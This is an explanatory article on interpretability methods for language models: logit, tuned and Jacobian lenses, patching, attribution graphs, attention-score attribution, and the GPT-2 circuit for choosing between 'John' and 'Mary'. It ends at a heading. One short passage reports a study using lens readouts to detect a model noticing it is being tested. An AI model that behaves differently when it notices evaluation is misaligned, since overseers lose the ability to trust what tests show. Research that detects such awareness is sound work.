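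A low rank at one position may also mean only that the information is at another. nostalgebraist used a text that says "when people say plasma" and later repeats "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma" again, but at the last position the word ranked low until the final layers. At the position of the first "plasma", it ranked high throughout the network. This would fit an induction head that copies the word to the last position late in the network.

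### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues tried to fix these faults with a small trained correction for each layer, which they called the tuned lens:

$$z_v = u_v \cdot \mathrm{LN}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ approximates what the later layers add on average. The matrix $A_\ell$ translates the directions that layer $\ell$ uses into those that the final layer uses. For GPT-2 small, the two contain about 590,000 numbers per layer. Training adjusts only these numbers, leaving the model unchanged, to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final ones. The target is the model's own output, not the token that came next in the text, so training does not reward the lens for learning facts about text that the model has not learned.

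The readout shows what a trained probe can predict from the model's intermediate state. It was less biased than the logit lens and closer to the model's final output in every model family tested, including those where the logit lens had failed.

The tuned lens uses a trained map to predict the model's final output from an intermediate state, but that output also depends on the later layers. The state after layer 10, for example, may not yet contain the answer, only information from which the map can predict it. A good prediction from the tuned lens is therefore weak evidence that the model has already computed the answer by that layer.

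### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a third method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). They developed it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The J-lens also multiplies the state by a matrix, but the matrix comes from measuring how the model responds to small changes.

Imagine nudging one number in the residual stream at layer $\ell$. The nudge passes through the remaining layers and slightly changes the final state at this position and, through attention, at later positions. The Jacobian is the table of these sensitivities, with one entry for each pair of an intermediate number and a final number. Gurnee and colleagues average it over 1,000 prompts, over every starting position t and over every position t′ from t onwards:

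$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}\,\frac{\partial h_L(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}, \qquad z_v = u_v \cdot \mathrm{LN}(J_\ell h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell(t)$ is the state after layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $h_L(t')$ is the final state at position $t'$. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. The J-lens lists the words that a state makes the model more likely to say, now or later, on average across contexts. The averaging matters because a state can make a word more likely in one prompt for reasons specific to that prompt.

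*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) rewrites each token's score as an inner product between the state and a fixed direction for that token. Apart from the normalisation, that direction is $J_\ell^{\top} u_v$, whereas the logit lens uses $u_v$ itself.

The J-lens includes later positions because a model's state can affect more than the next token. Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives an example in a review that Anthropic invited and published in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up facts such as "basketball" and "Chicago" before it is clear which the text will need. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next token, but the state makes it more likely later in the text. Nanda points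 out that in Anthropic's tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the measured advantage comes from the later positions.

### One state, three readouts

A toy example shows how the lenses can give different predictions. Suppose the residual stream at some middle layer has only four numbers: a = 1, b = 2, c = 1 and d = 1. The unembedding takes the logit of "Mary" from a and the logit of "John" from b, without normalisation. Later layers add 2c to a and never use d. But in the training text, d is 1 when a later head copies "Mary" from an earlier position and 0 otherwise. This copying adds another 3 to a.

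| | Mary | John |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | a = 1 | b = 2 |
| Jacobian lens | a + 2c = 3 | b = 2 |
| Tuned lens | a + 2c + 3d = 6 | b = 2 |
| Model's final output | 6 | 2 |

The logit lens ranks "John" above "Mary" because it doesn't detect c. The tuned lens predicts the output exactly, but half of its score for "Mary" comes from d, which has no effect on anything. Setting d to 0 would lower the tuned lens's score for "Mary" to 3, while the model would still output 6. The J-lens ignores d because d has no effect, so it doesn't predict what the later head will do.

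Nanda's explanation for the difference is roughly that a map fitted by regression picks up concepts that later layers usually compute in such a context, whereas a tiny nudge is too small to trigger those computations.

Real states are less clear-cut. Belrose and colleagues searched Pythia 410M for the directions that affected the tuned lens most, then erased each one from the model's own residual stream. Directions that mattered more to the lens also tended to matter more to the model (a rank correlation of 0.89), and they found none that mattered to the lens alone, so they found nothing quite like d. But a direction can still affect the lens and the model differently. In Pythia 160M, changes to the state had less similar effects on the lens and the final output in early layers than in late ones.

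Gurnee and colleagues found a stronger version of the problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the model, the tuned lens predicted the output better than the logit lens only because of $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input, and its matrix had almost no effect. In later layers, the tuned lens tended to show the answer without the intermediate steps. For example, one prompt requires the model to identify Mars before it can answer "red". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38 percent of the way through the layers, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red".

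### "Count to five and introspect deeply"

When Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply", it counted to five. Besides numbers, the J-lens showed "Thoughts", "AI", "claude" and "consciousness" near the top of its ranking. The words "halfway" and "done" followed the progress of the count, although neither is in the prompt or the reply. The readout switched to the next token only in the last few layers.

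So a token near the top of a J-lens readout need not be a candidate for the next position. "Consciousness" was never a likely continuation of a count to five. Someone who read the lists as a shrinking set of candidates would conclude that "consciousness" had been a possible next token and was later eliminated, but the word may have served a different purpose.

The same thing happened when the model had to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", the top candidate was "orange" over a range of layers, until "edly" replaced it near the last layer.

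In another experiment, the researchers tested whether these words play any part in the computation. They asked the model to think of a sport and then name it, and it answered "Soccer". When they removed the state's component along the J-lens direction for "Soccer" and added an equal amount along the direction for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". The direction therefore influenced the answer in this case, but a word on a J-lens list need not always have such an effect.

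They also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires an intermediate step whose result is a known single word that appears in neither the prompt nor the output. The J-lens was best at finding this hidden word in all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest in two sets and large in the other four. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing in two sets, but the next token in those two was a full stop or a line break, which is what a lens trained to predict the next token should show.

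### What the Jacobian lens misses

The J-lens has one direction per vocabulary token, so it can't name a concept that takes several tokens. On a transcript about blackmail, its top entries included the fragments "black" and "ext". Gurnee and colleagues extended it with the template lens, which averages the model's states just before each of about 12,700 common words. The template lens found "blackmail" directly. But like the tuned lens, it learns from correlations, so it sometimes produced the answer too early.

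A list of words also doesn't show how they relate. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might appear together without showing whether the model has connected them. Some lists make no sense to a human reader.

The readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the informative range in Sonnet 4.5 as about 38 to 92 percent of the depth. Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether the early layers contain nothing that the model could put into words or whether the lens fails to read what is there.

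Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, give some reason to suspect the lens. No single matrix can reproduce what many non-linear layers do, and the error grows with the number of layers left. They also prove that the average Jacobian is the best linear predictor of the later states if the intermediate states follow a Gaussian distribution. Real states don't, which adds a second error. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were largest in the layers furthest from the output. (The proof treats the later states as a function of this one state. In a transformer they also depend on other positions, so the average Jacobian and the best predictor can differ even with Gaussian states, as they did over d in the toy example.)

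Their analysis also suggests that averaging over all pairs of positions is wasteful, because a small share of the pairs accounts for most of the sensitivity. When they rebuilt the lens from the most sensitive 20 percent of pairs, the average number of layer and position combinations at which an expected concept ranked in the top ten rose from 18.7 to 22.1. They then left out each position's effect on its own output, to isolate the concepts from next-token prediction. The J-lens got worse at both finding concepts and predicting the next token, so the two jobs may be hard to separate. They describe the work as in progress.

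### The test on GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting Sonnet 4.5's next token, and that it did worse than even the logit lens in most layers. They call this "a feature rather than a defect". An independent test on GPT-2 small found the same weakness, but more severe. The tester fitted a J-lens on 30 text sequences, then used 60 new prompts to check how highly each lens ranked the full model's top token. The J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers. Its median rank for that token was in the thousands in the early layers and between about 5 and 38 in the last two, while the logit lens's median rank was between 1 and 43 across all the layers.

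Refitting on 150 sequences changed little. Leaving out the first 32 positions of each sequence, where the vectors can be unusually large, improved the average early-layer rank from about 8,300 to about 400, but that was still far behind. In GPT-2 medium, the J-lens had the better rank at one of 23 layers, 220 compared with 221.

Next-token recovery is not a fair test of the claim that the J-lens shows concepts the model may use later. In the counting example, a lens that ranked the next number first at every layer would get a perfect score but miss everything about introspection. Testing on GPT-2 also favours the logit lens, which nostalgebraist developed on that model.

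Ranks can also mislead because GPT-2's final normalisation adds a fixed offset that favours common tokens whatever the state, and both lenses include it. When the tester removed its effect, the median rank at the earliest layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. The logit lens still did better, but much of its success at early layers had come from the offset. In another variant, the tester set 99 percent of the J-lens matrix to zero. The J-lens then beat the logit lens at 7 of the 11 layers, but it did so by producing commas, spaces and other filler for nearly every prompt.

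The J-lens also did worse than the logit lens on a fairer measure, the probability given to the tokens at the next five positions. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, its probabilities for these tokens were typically thousands of times lower than the logit lens's. In GPT-2 medium, the gap was wider for the later positions than for the first. This is evidence against the J-lens as a predictor of upcoming text in small models. It is weaker evidence about how well the J-lens detects concepts, since many of the next five tokens will be grammatical words, and a concept such as "halfway" may never be written down. The test did not include prompts with a hidden intermediate step that GPT-2 can solve, which would match Anthropic's comparison more closely. Still, the logit lens looks like the better choice for following how "Mary" overtakes "John" in GPT-2.

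### Nanda's replication

Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a J-lens for a much larger open model, Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts. The results were mixed:

- They reproduced the findings on multilingual prompts and on misspelled words, and counted word association as a success despite low scores, because their data allowed only one correct answer.
- Swapping the item that the model was about to name had a weak effect in the right direction.
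- On questions that need two facts, swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the final answer always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris whose directions are closely related.
- Poetry and arithmetic failed. He puts this down to possible mistakes in the experiment or to a weaker model.

Nanda is nevertheless persuaded that models store intermediate results in a form that both the logit lens and the J-lens can partly read, and that the J-lens reads it better. He takes no strong position on the paper's comparison with the global workspace, a theory of human consciousness.

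The replication also showed that what the J-lens can display depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Several of these tokens appeared in the readout after puns, crossword clues and lines of verse without context. When the team pushed the model's states away from the directions for these tokens, the model recognised puns and other wordplay less often. A model with an English vocabulary might represent the same thing, but the J-lens would have no single token to show it.

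Nanda expects the J-lens to be better at suggesting hypotheses about a model than at confirming them, and he expects many false positives. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested how well J-lens readouts from just before a model's answer predict whether it will produce a marker of having noticed that it was being tested. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Anthropic's way of scoring the readout reached a median of 0.53 over four sets of prompts. A longer list of relevant words raised the median to 0.72, but on one of the four sets neither version did better than chance.

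## How do researchers test whether a head changed the prediction?

A lens can show that "Mary" has overtaken "John" by some layer, and direct logit attribution can show which head wrote in the direction of "Mary". Neither shows what the model would have predicted without that head. To test whether the head changed the prediction, researchers change its output, run the rest of the network again and compare the logit difference before and after. The conclusions they can draw depend on what they replace the original output with.

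### Removing a head's output

The simplest method is zero ablation, in which the researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces the head's output with zero and lets the later layers compute as usual. If the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" falls from 3.5 to 1.5, the head's output affected the prediction, though not necessarily because it carried information about the names. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced the circuit that GPT-2 small uses for the John and Mary problem and found zero ablation noisy. Later components may rely on a head's average output as a kind of constant, which zero ablation also removes.

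Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of reference texts. This removes what varies across the texts and keeps what they share, so the choice of texts matters. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template so that the grammar stayed fixed. If they had used sentences of the John and Mary type, the average would still have contained the information that one name occurs twice, because that is true of every such sentence. With the three-name average, the head's output can still indicate that a name should come next, but not which name. A fall in the logit difference is then evidence that the head's original output helped to distinguish the two names.

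A small fall is harder to interpret because the head could still have contributed a lot in the normal run. Another head may do the same job, or a later one may make up for the loss (self-repair).

### Swapping outputs between prompts

In activation patching, a researcher saves the model's activations on one prompt, runs the model on a second prompt, and replaces one activation with the corresponding saved one. For the bottle-of-milk sentence, a suitable second prompt has "Mary gave" instead of "John gave", which makes "John" the right answer. Because the prompts differ only in who gives and who receives, the patch can carry over only that difference.

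Noising puts an activation from the changed prompt into the original run to test whether the original activation was necessary for the original answer. Denoising puts an activation from the original prompt into the changed run to test whether it is sufficient to bring that answer back. If the logit difference is 3.5 on the original prompt and −3.5 on the changed one, a denoising patch that raises it to 0 has restored half of the effect.

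Heimersheim and Nanda warn that noising and denoising can give different results for the same head. Suppose a later head needs input from two earlier heads. Noising either of them breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one restores nothing, because the other still has the wrong input. If input from either one is enough, noising only one has no effect, and denoising only one restores the behaviour.

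They also describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer, because its saved value already reflects everything that came before. A researcher who used only denoising would therefore miss the head, while noising finds both the head and the neuron.

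Patching also can't detect anything that the two prompts have in common. With "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of", it can find the components that deal with the person, but not those that make the answer a country. In the bottle-of-milk sentence, a head that raises every name above "the" and "store" does much of the narrowing, but a test that only swaps the roles of John and Mary will not find it.

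Replacing a head's output with real activations from another prompt usually disturbs the network less than replacing it with zeros, but it can still produce combinations of activations that never occur in normal use. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that patching estimates include interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the original and the patched activations.

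### Patching a single path

Ordinary patching lets the change spread through every later layer, so it doesn't distinguish a head that raises "Mary" itself from one that only redirects another head. Wang and colleagues developed path patching to separate the two. It tests the effect of one head, the sender, on one receiver, which can be another head's queries, keys or values, or the final residual stream:

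1. Run the model on the original prompt and on one with different names, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output from the other prompt. Hold every other head at its original output, but let the MLPs and normalisations recompute.
3. Save the value that the receiver would have had in this run.
4. Run the original prompt once more, set the receiver to the saved value and let everything after it compute normally.

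The change in logit difference measures the sender's effect through this one connection. When the receiver is the final residual stream, it measures the head's effect on the logits that doesn't pass through any other head. The effect can still pass through MLPs, and direct logit attribution leaves out that part. Wang and colleagues averaged each measurement over more than 200 pairs of prompts. They worked backwards from the logits, looking first for heads that affect the output and then for heads that affect those heads.

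Path patching can also distinguish two arrangements that look the same in ordinary patching. In one, head A affects the output only through head B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads A's result and strengthens or weakens it.

### Attribution graphs

These tests change one component or connection at a time. A whole head or MLP is a coarse unit because it can perform several unrelated functions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) introduced attribution graphs, which map the steps behind one prediction in terms of features.

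Researchers first train a second network, called a transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. It has up to 30 million features, but only about a hundred are active at each position. When they replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most probable token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. To study an individual prompt, they therefore add back the difference between the transcoder's outputs and the MLPs' outputs, so that the two match exactly.

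The graph has a node for each input token, active feature, error and likely output token. The strength of the connection from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined weight of all the linear paths between them. The connections into a feature add up to its total input. This works only if everything between the features is linear, so the researchers freeze the attention weights and the scale of each normalisation at the values they had on that prompt. A pruning step then removes about 90 percent of the nodes, at a cost of about 20 percent of the behaviour explained.

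*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is software that builds such graphs for open models of up to 14 billion parameters. By default, it starts from the ten most probable next tokens, or fewer if a smaller set already holds 95 percent of the probability. To compare two candidates, it can also start from the difference between their logits.

In one of the graphs from Ameisen and colleagues, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote the first letter of their word in the right position, and together they promote "DAG". The word "National" has almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly affects where heads attend, which the graph leaves out because the attention weights are frozen.

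The omission is more serious with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude Haiku 3.5 completes with "Sally". The graph shows a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the output "Sally", but not why the heads attended to "Sally" rather than "sad" or "visiting". In an induction circuit, where the heads attend determines the answer.

The graph also omits inactive features. If one feature keeps another inactive, the second does not appear, although its inactivity may be why a candidate stayed low. Researchers can find such cases by comparing two prompts, but they need some idea of what to look for.

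### Explaining an attention score

Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues wrote in a progress note, *Progress on Attention*, that the core remaining problem was explaining why models attend where they do. Four months after the first attribution graphs, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) published a method for this, QK attribution, in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*.

The method begins with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite the residual stream as a sum of a few active features. Suppose the vector at the query position i is the sum of features $f_m$ with activations $a_m$, and the vector at the key position j is the sum of features $g_n$ with activations $b_n$. The attention score is a product of the two vectors, so it can be multiplied out:

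$$s_j = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{m,n} a_m\, b_n\; f_m^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, g_n \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

Each term pairs one query-side feature with one key-side feature. A positive term increases attention to the position, and a negative term reduces it. With 100 active features on each side there are 10,000 pairs, so the researchers rank the terms by size and examine the largest.

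They also need to know which heads to examine. For a connection from feature s, with direction $v_s$, to feature t in the next layer, the part that passes through attention is a sum over heads:

$$\sum_h a_s\, a_t\,\left(v_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{h}\, v_s\right)\alpha^{h}$$

where $\alpha^h$ is head h's attention weight from the target's position to the source's. Each term is called a head loading. It has the same two ingredients as a head's contribution to a logit: how much the head attends, and what it does with what it finds. The formula covers only adjacent layers because the number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers in between. Features at every layer avoid this problem, but the connections through MLPs are then no longer linear and may hold only for the one prompt.

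In the Aunt Sally prompt, the connections from the first "Sally" to the output depended on a small set of heads. Their attention scores came mainly from a general match to any name and a more specific match to names of aunts and uncles. The specific match depended on a feature at "Sally" that marks it as the name of an aunt or uncle. Earlier heads had produced that feature by attending from "Sally" back to "Aunt".

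To test this explanation, Kamath and colleagues took the heads with high loadings, about 3 to 10 percent of all heads, and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from the keys of those heads only. The OV circuits still received the original vector, so the heads could copy "Sally" as well as before if they attended to it. The model stopped copying and predicted generic aunt names instead, which is good evidence that the key-side features caused these heads to find "Sally". The researchers had to change many heads, probably because later heads began to attend to "Sally" when earlier ones stopped. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

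Similar changes can raise the probability of candidates that attention had suppressed. When prompted in French for the opposite of "petit" (small), the model predicts "grand" (big). Weakening the query-side features for "opposite" shifted the prediction toward synonyms of "petit", such as "faible" (weak).

Kamath and colleagues point out that QK attribution explains a position's score but not how the scores of other positions affect its weight. Suppose "Sally" has a score of 4 and two other positions have scores of 1. After the softmax, "Sally" gets 91 percent of the weight. If one of the other scores rises to 4, the weight on "Sally" falls to 49 percent, even though its own score and the feature pairs behind it are the same. The method gives the feature pairs for every position, but researchers still have to search by hand for the ones that kept another position's score low.

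### Two methods from 2026

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, account for this competition by using the attention weight after the softmax. They split the input to a head into small signals. Each signal is the part of one earlier component's output that lies along one direction the head's QK matrix reads. They rank the signals by their estimated effect on the attention weight, then remove them in order, recomputing the weight after each removal, until the weight falls below a threshold. A signal counts only if it increases attention to the chosen position relative to the others. On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, the method produced graphs averaging 154 connections, compared with 639 for an earlier version that ignored the softmax. An automatic check found a meaningful description for 63 percent of the signals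 in GPT-2 small but only 31 percent in the larger Gemma-2 2B.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that the researcher chooses. They collect queries q together with keys k that match them in this property and keys that don't, and compare the averages of their products:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{no match}]$$

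If the two groups are otherwise equal, the difference contains only the interaction due to the chosen property. A singular value decomposition then finds the query and key directions that account for that interaction.

Researchers tested heads in Llama 3.1-8B that pick out one category from a list, such as the fruits. For each of five categories, a single direction in the queries and a single direction in the keys distinguished that category from the others. When the researchers swapped this part of the keys between a fruit and an animal, some of the attention moved from the fruit to the animal. The rest did not move, so these heads must also use other information. In another test, the model read which objects were in which boxes and had to name the box with the jam. Some heads found it partly by the order of the objects and partly by the word "jam". Changing either part of the keys moved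 some of the attention, and changing both moved most of it.

The covariance method needs no sparse autoencoder, but it can only find properties the researcher thought of in advance, whereas QK attribution can find unexpected pairs. Lee and colleagues also measured attention, not the next-token prediction, so their experiments do not show which candidates became more likely.

### Judging a whole circuit

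Once researchers have a list of important heads, they need to check whether it explains the behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria. Let M be the whole model, C the circuit, and F the average logit difference after mean-ablating everything left out.

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone performs about as well as the model, so $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** the two stay similar when the same parts are removed from both. For every set K of components in C, $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small.
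- **Minimality:** every component matters. For each component v, there is some set K such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's performance.

Completeness tests whether an explanation has missed redundant circuits. If a model contains two identical circuits and either one is enough, a researcher who finds only the first will still get a perfect score for faithfulness. Removing that circuit from both the explanation and the model reveals the omission, because the explanation then has no components left while the model still works.

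The circuit for names retained 87 percent of GPT-2 small's logit difference, 3.10 out of 3.56. Each component mattered to the result: once a suitable set of other components had been removed, removing it as well changed the result by at least 1 percent of the original difference. The circuit and the model behaved similarly when the researchers removed the same random sets or whole classes of heads from both. But a search for the worst case found sets whose removal made the two differ by up to 3.09, almost as much as the original logit difference. A simpler circuit without several classes of heads reproduced the model's logit difference about as well as the full circuit, so this measure alone was a poor guide to which circuit explained more.

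### When the more faithful circuit behaves worse

Automated methods now search for circuits and often use faithfulness to choose among them. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether faithfulness can be used to pick the better of two circuits of equal size. They used four tasks with published circuits, including the John and Mary task, and ten tasks from InterpBench, a set of small models each built to contain a known circuit.

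The researchers scored each circuit on faithfulness and behaviour. The faithfulness score measured how close the circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's on 100 prompts. The behaviour score measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the full model (or, in one task about years, an acceptable answer) on 100 other prompts. For the behaviour score, they always replaced signals from outside the circuit with signals from other prompts, which is called resampling. For faithfulness, they tried resampling and also tried replacing the signals with averages or zeros. They counted a pair of circuits as misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness score had the lower behaviour score.

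Four automated methods produced the circuits. On the four published tasks with resampling, faithfulness misranked between 13.2 and 24.4 percent of the pairs, depending on the method. The overall rates rose with cruder replacements:

| Replacement used for faithfulness | Pairs misranked, published tasks | Pairs misranked, InterpBench |
|---|---|---|
| Signals from other prompts | 18.0% | 8.7% |
| Averages | 27.6% | 12.0% |
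| Zeros | 41.2% | 28.9% |

Logit difference was hardly better, with 16.4 percent of pairs misranked on the published tasks under resampling.

Many of these errors are small. Under resampling, the preferred circuit in a misranked pair was worse by 1 to 2 percentage points on average. Some disagreement is also normal, because a small shift in probabilities can change an answer that was nearly tied. But some errors were large. In one InterpBench task, the researchers compared the known circuit with altered versions of it. With zeros as the replacement, ranking by faithfulness favored the worse circuit in 72 percent of the comparisons, and that circuit was worse by an average of 61 points.

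Geng and colleagues trace the problem to how the test changes the rest of the network. The components in a circuit still read from the residual stream, which now partly consists of replacement values. Suppose component P normally adds 4 to the logit difference, but only while it receives a constant signal from a head outside the circuit, and component R always adds 2. Setting the outside head to zero stops P from working, so a circuit with R looks better than one with P, even though P adds twice as much in the intact model. Resampling would avoid this error because the signal is the same in every prompt, but a signal that varies between prompts can still cause it.

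To test this explanation, they took 100 pairs of circuits that were also misranked on the second set of prompts. They restored some of the outside signals to their normal values without changing the circuits. In 96 pairs, some restoration made the better circuit rank higher on faithfulness, even on prompts that had not been used to find that restoration. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5 percent of the groups of outside connections was enough.

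The repaired score does not replace the old one, because the search allowed up to 50 attempts per pair and a restored signal may bring in information that the circuit could not compute itself. The behaviour score also comes from a network with replaced signals, and it checks only the answers, which a circuit can get right using a different method from the model's.

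## How does a model keep one name and rule out another?

The John and Mary sentences belong to a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is the name that has occurred only once. Wang and colleagues chose the task because it is ordinary English but simple enough to describe as an algorithm: find the names, drop any that occur twice and output the one that is left. They found 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that perform this task and sorted them into seven classes.

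GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of 100,000 prompts, which were built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The logit difference averaged 3.56, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. But the average probability of the right name was only 49 percent.

### The other half of the probability

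If "Mary" has 49 percent and "John" is 35 times less probable, "John" has about 1.4 percent. Averages over many prompts don't combine exactly like this, but roughly half of the probability must be on tokens that are neither name. In the bottle-of-milk sentence, these included "the", "them", "his" and "her". So the model has nearly ruled out "John", but not other ways of continuing the sentence. The 99.3 percent figure doesn't account for these other tokens because it compares only the two names' logits.

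One measure can also change while the other barely does. As a control for another experiment, Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence about the subject, so that "John" occurred three times. The average probability of "Mary" rose from 49 to 59 percent, but the logit difference rose only from 3.55 to 3.64. Almost all of the extra probability must therefore have come from tokens other than "John".

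### Working back from the logits

Wang and colleagues started at the output and used path patching to find the heads that affect the logits directly. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Three of them, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer.head, both counted from zero), made the right name more likely. Two others, the negative name movers, made it less likely.

The three helpful heads are the name movers. At the last position, they put an average attention weight of 0.59 on "Mary". The weight they put on a name correlates at above 0.81 with how far their output points towards that name's logit.

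To check that name mover heads copy names in general, the researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix as if the head attended only to that position, and applied the unembedding. The name was among the top five tokens in more than 95 percent of cases for each name mover head, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

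So these heads can copy "John" as well as "Mary". Their queries and keys determine where they attend, and therefore which name they copy. The key at "Mary" probably contains little information about the answer, because "Mary" comes before the second "John" and tokens can't attend to later ones. For this reason, Wang and colleagues looked for heads that change the name movers' queries at the last position.

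Wang and colleagues found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that they called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence. These heads attend from "to" back to the second "John", with an average weight of 0.51. When the researchers replaced the heads' contribution to the name movers' queries with one from sentences with three unrelated names, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

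The S-inhibition heads depend mainly on what earlier heads have written at the second "John". Some of these, the duplicate token heads, attend from the second "John" to the first. Others, the induction heads, attend from the second "John" to "went", the word after the first "John". In repeated text, an induction head would promote "went" as the next token, but in this circuit its output signals that the name has occurred before, and where.

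### The circuit from beginning to end

In the order of the computation, the circuit looks like this:

| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2 | word after first "John" | first "John" | Lets induction heads find this word |
| Duplicate token | 3 | second "John" | first "John" | Marks the repetition and its position |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | word after first "John" | Marks the repetition and its position |
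| S-inhibition | 4 | "to" | second "John" | Steers name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | "to" | "Mary" | Raises "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | "to" | "Mary" | Lowers "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | "to" | varies | Takes over if name movers fail |

The model rules out "John" mainly at the attention stage, before the name movers have written anything. The S-inhibition heads work chiefly by changing the name movers' queries, which lowers the attention score for "John". Because the attention weights sum to one, this leaves more weight for the other positions, including "Mary". The name movers then copy a lot of "Mary" and little of "John", so no head has to subtract "John" from the logits.

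### Avoiding a name or avoiding a position

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from "John" by passing on which name to avoid (a token signal) or where that name first occurs (a position signal). Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching in the heads' outputs from other prompts. The table uses the original sentence as an example, but the numbers are averages over many prompts. Positive values favour "Mary", as before.

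| Names in the prompt that supplies the outputs | Repeated name | Its first position | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John | John | second | 3.55 |
| Anna and Tom … Tom | unrelated | second | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Mary | second | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | John | first | −0.99 |
| Tom and Anna … Tom | unrelated | first | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Mary | first | −3.16 |

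Reversing the position signal alone, as in the fourth row, is enough to put "John" ahead. Reversing the token signal alone is not. A simple sum fits the six results with an average error of 7 percent of the original logit difference:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it is reversed, and $t$ is 1 if the token signal is original, 0 if it is unrelated and −1 if it is reversed.

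In the last row, the name movers attend to "John" and copy that name. The researchers changed only the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads, which is good evidence that the same name movers will copy either name, depending on what the S-inhibition heads output.

Wang and colleagues couldn't say exactly what the position signal consists of. It seems to be relative, because outputs from sentences with longer openings worked just as well. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found that such signals are compact. A head's QK matrix in GPT-2 small has up to 64 pairs of directions that can contribute to an attention score, but usually 20 or fewer account for the score, and often only two or three do.

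Franco and colleagues later traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that GPT-2 small works differently depending on the order of the names. Name mover 9.9 takes part in both versions, but the signals entering its query point in partly opposite directions. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads label "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. An S-inhibition head writes the same feature at "to", and 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because the two match. When the right name comes first, as in the Mary and John prompt, the features are more general signs of parallel structure. (A language model wrote these descriptions, so they are suggestive at best.)

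This makes the word "inhibition" a little misleading. In the Kelly example, the head finds the right name partly by a positive match. But as with logits, only the gap between the two scores matters, so we can't tell from the attention pattern alone whether the head is keeping one name or excluding the other.

### Backup name movers

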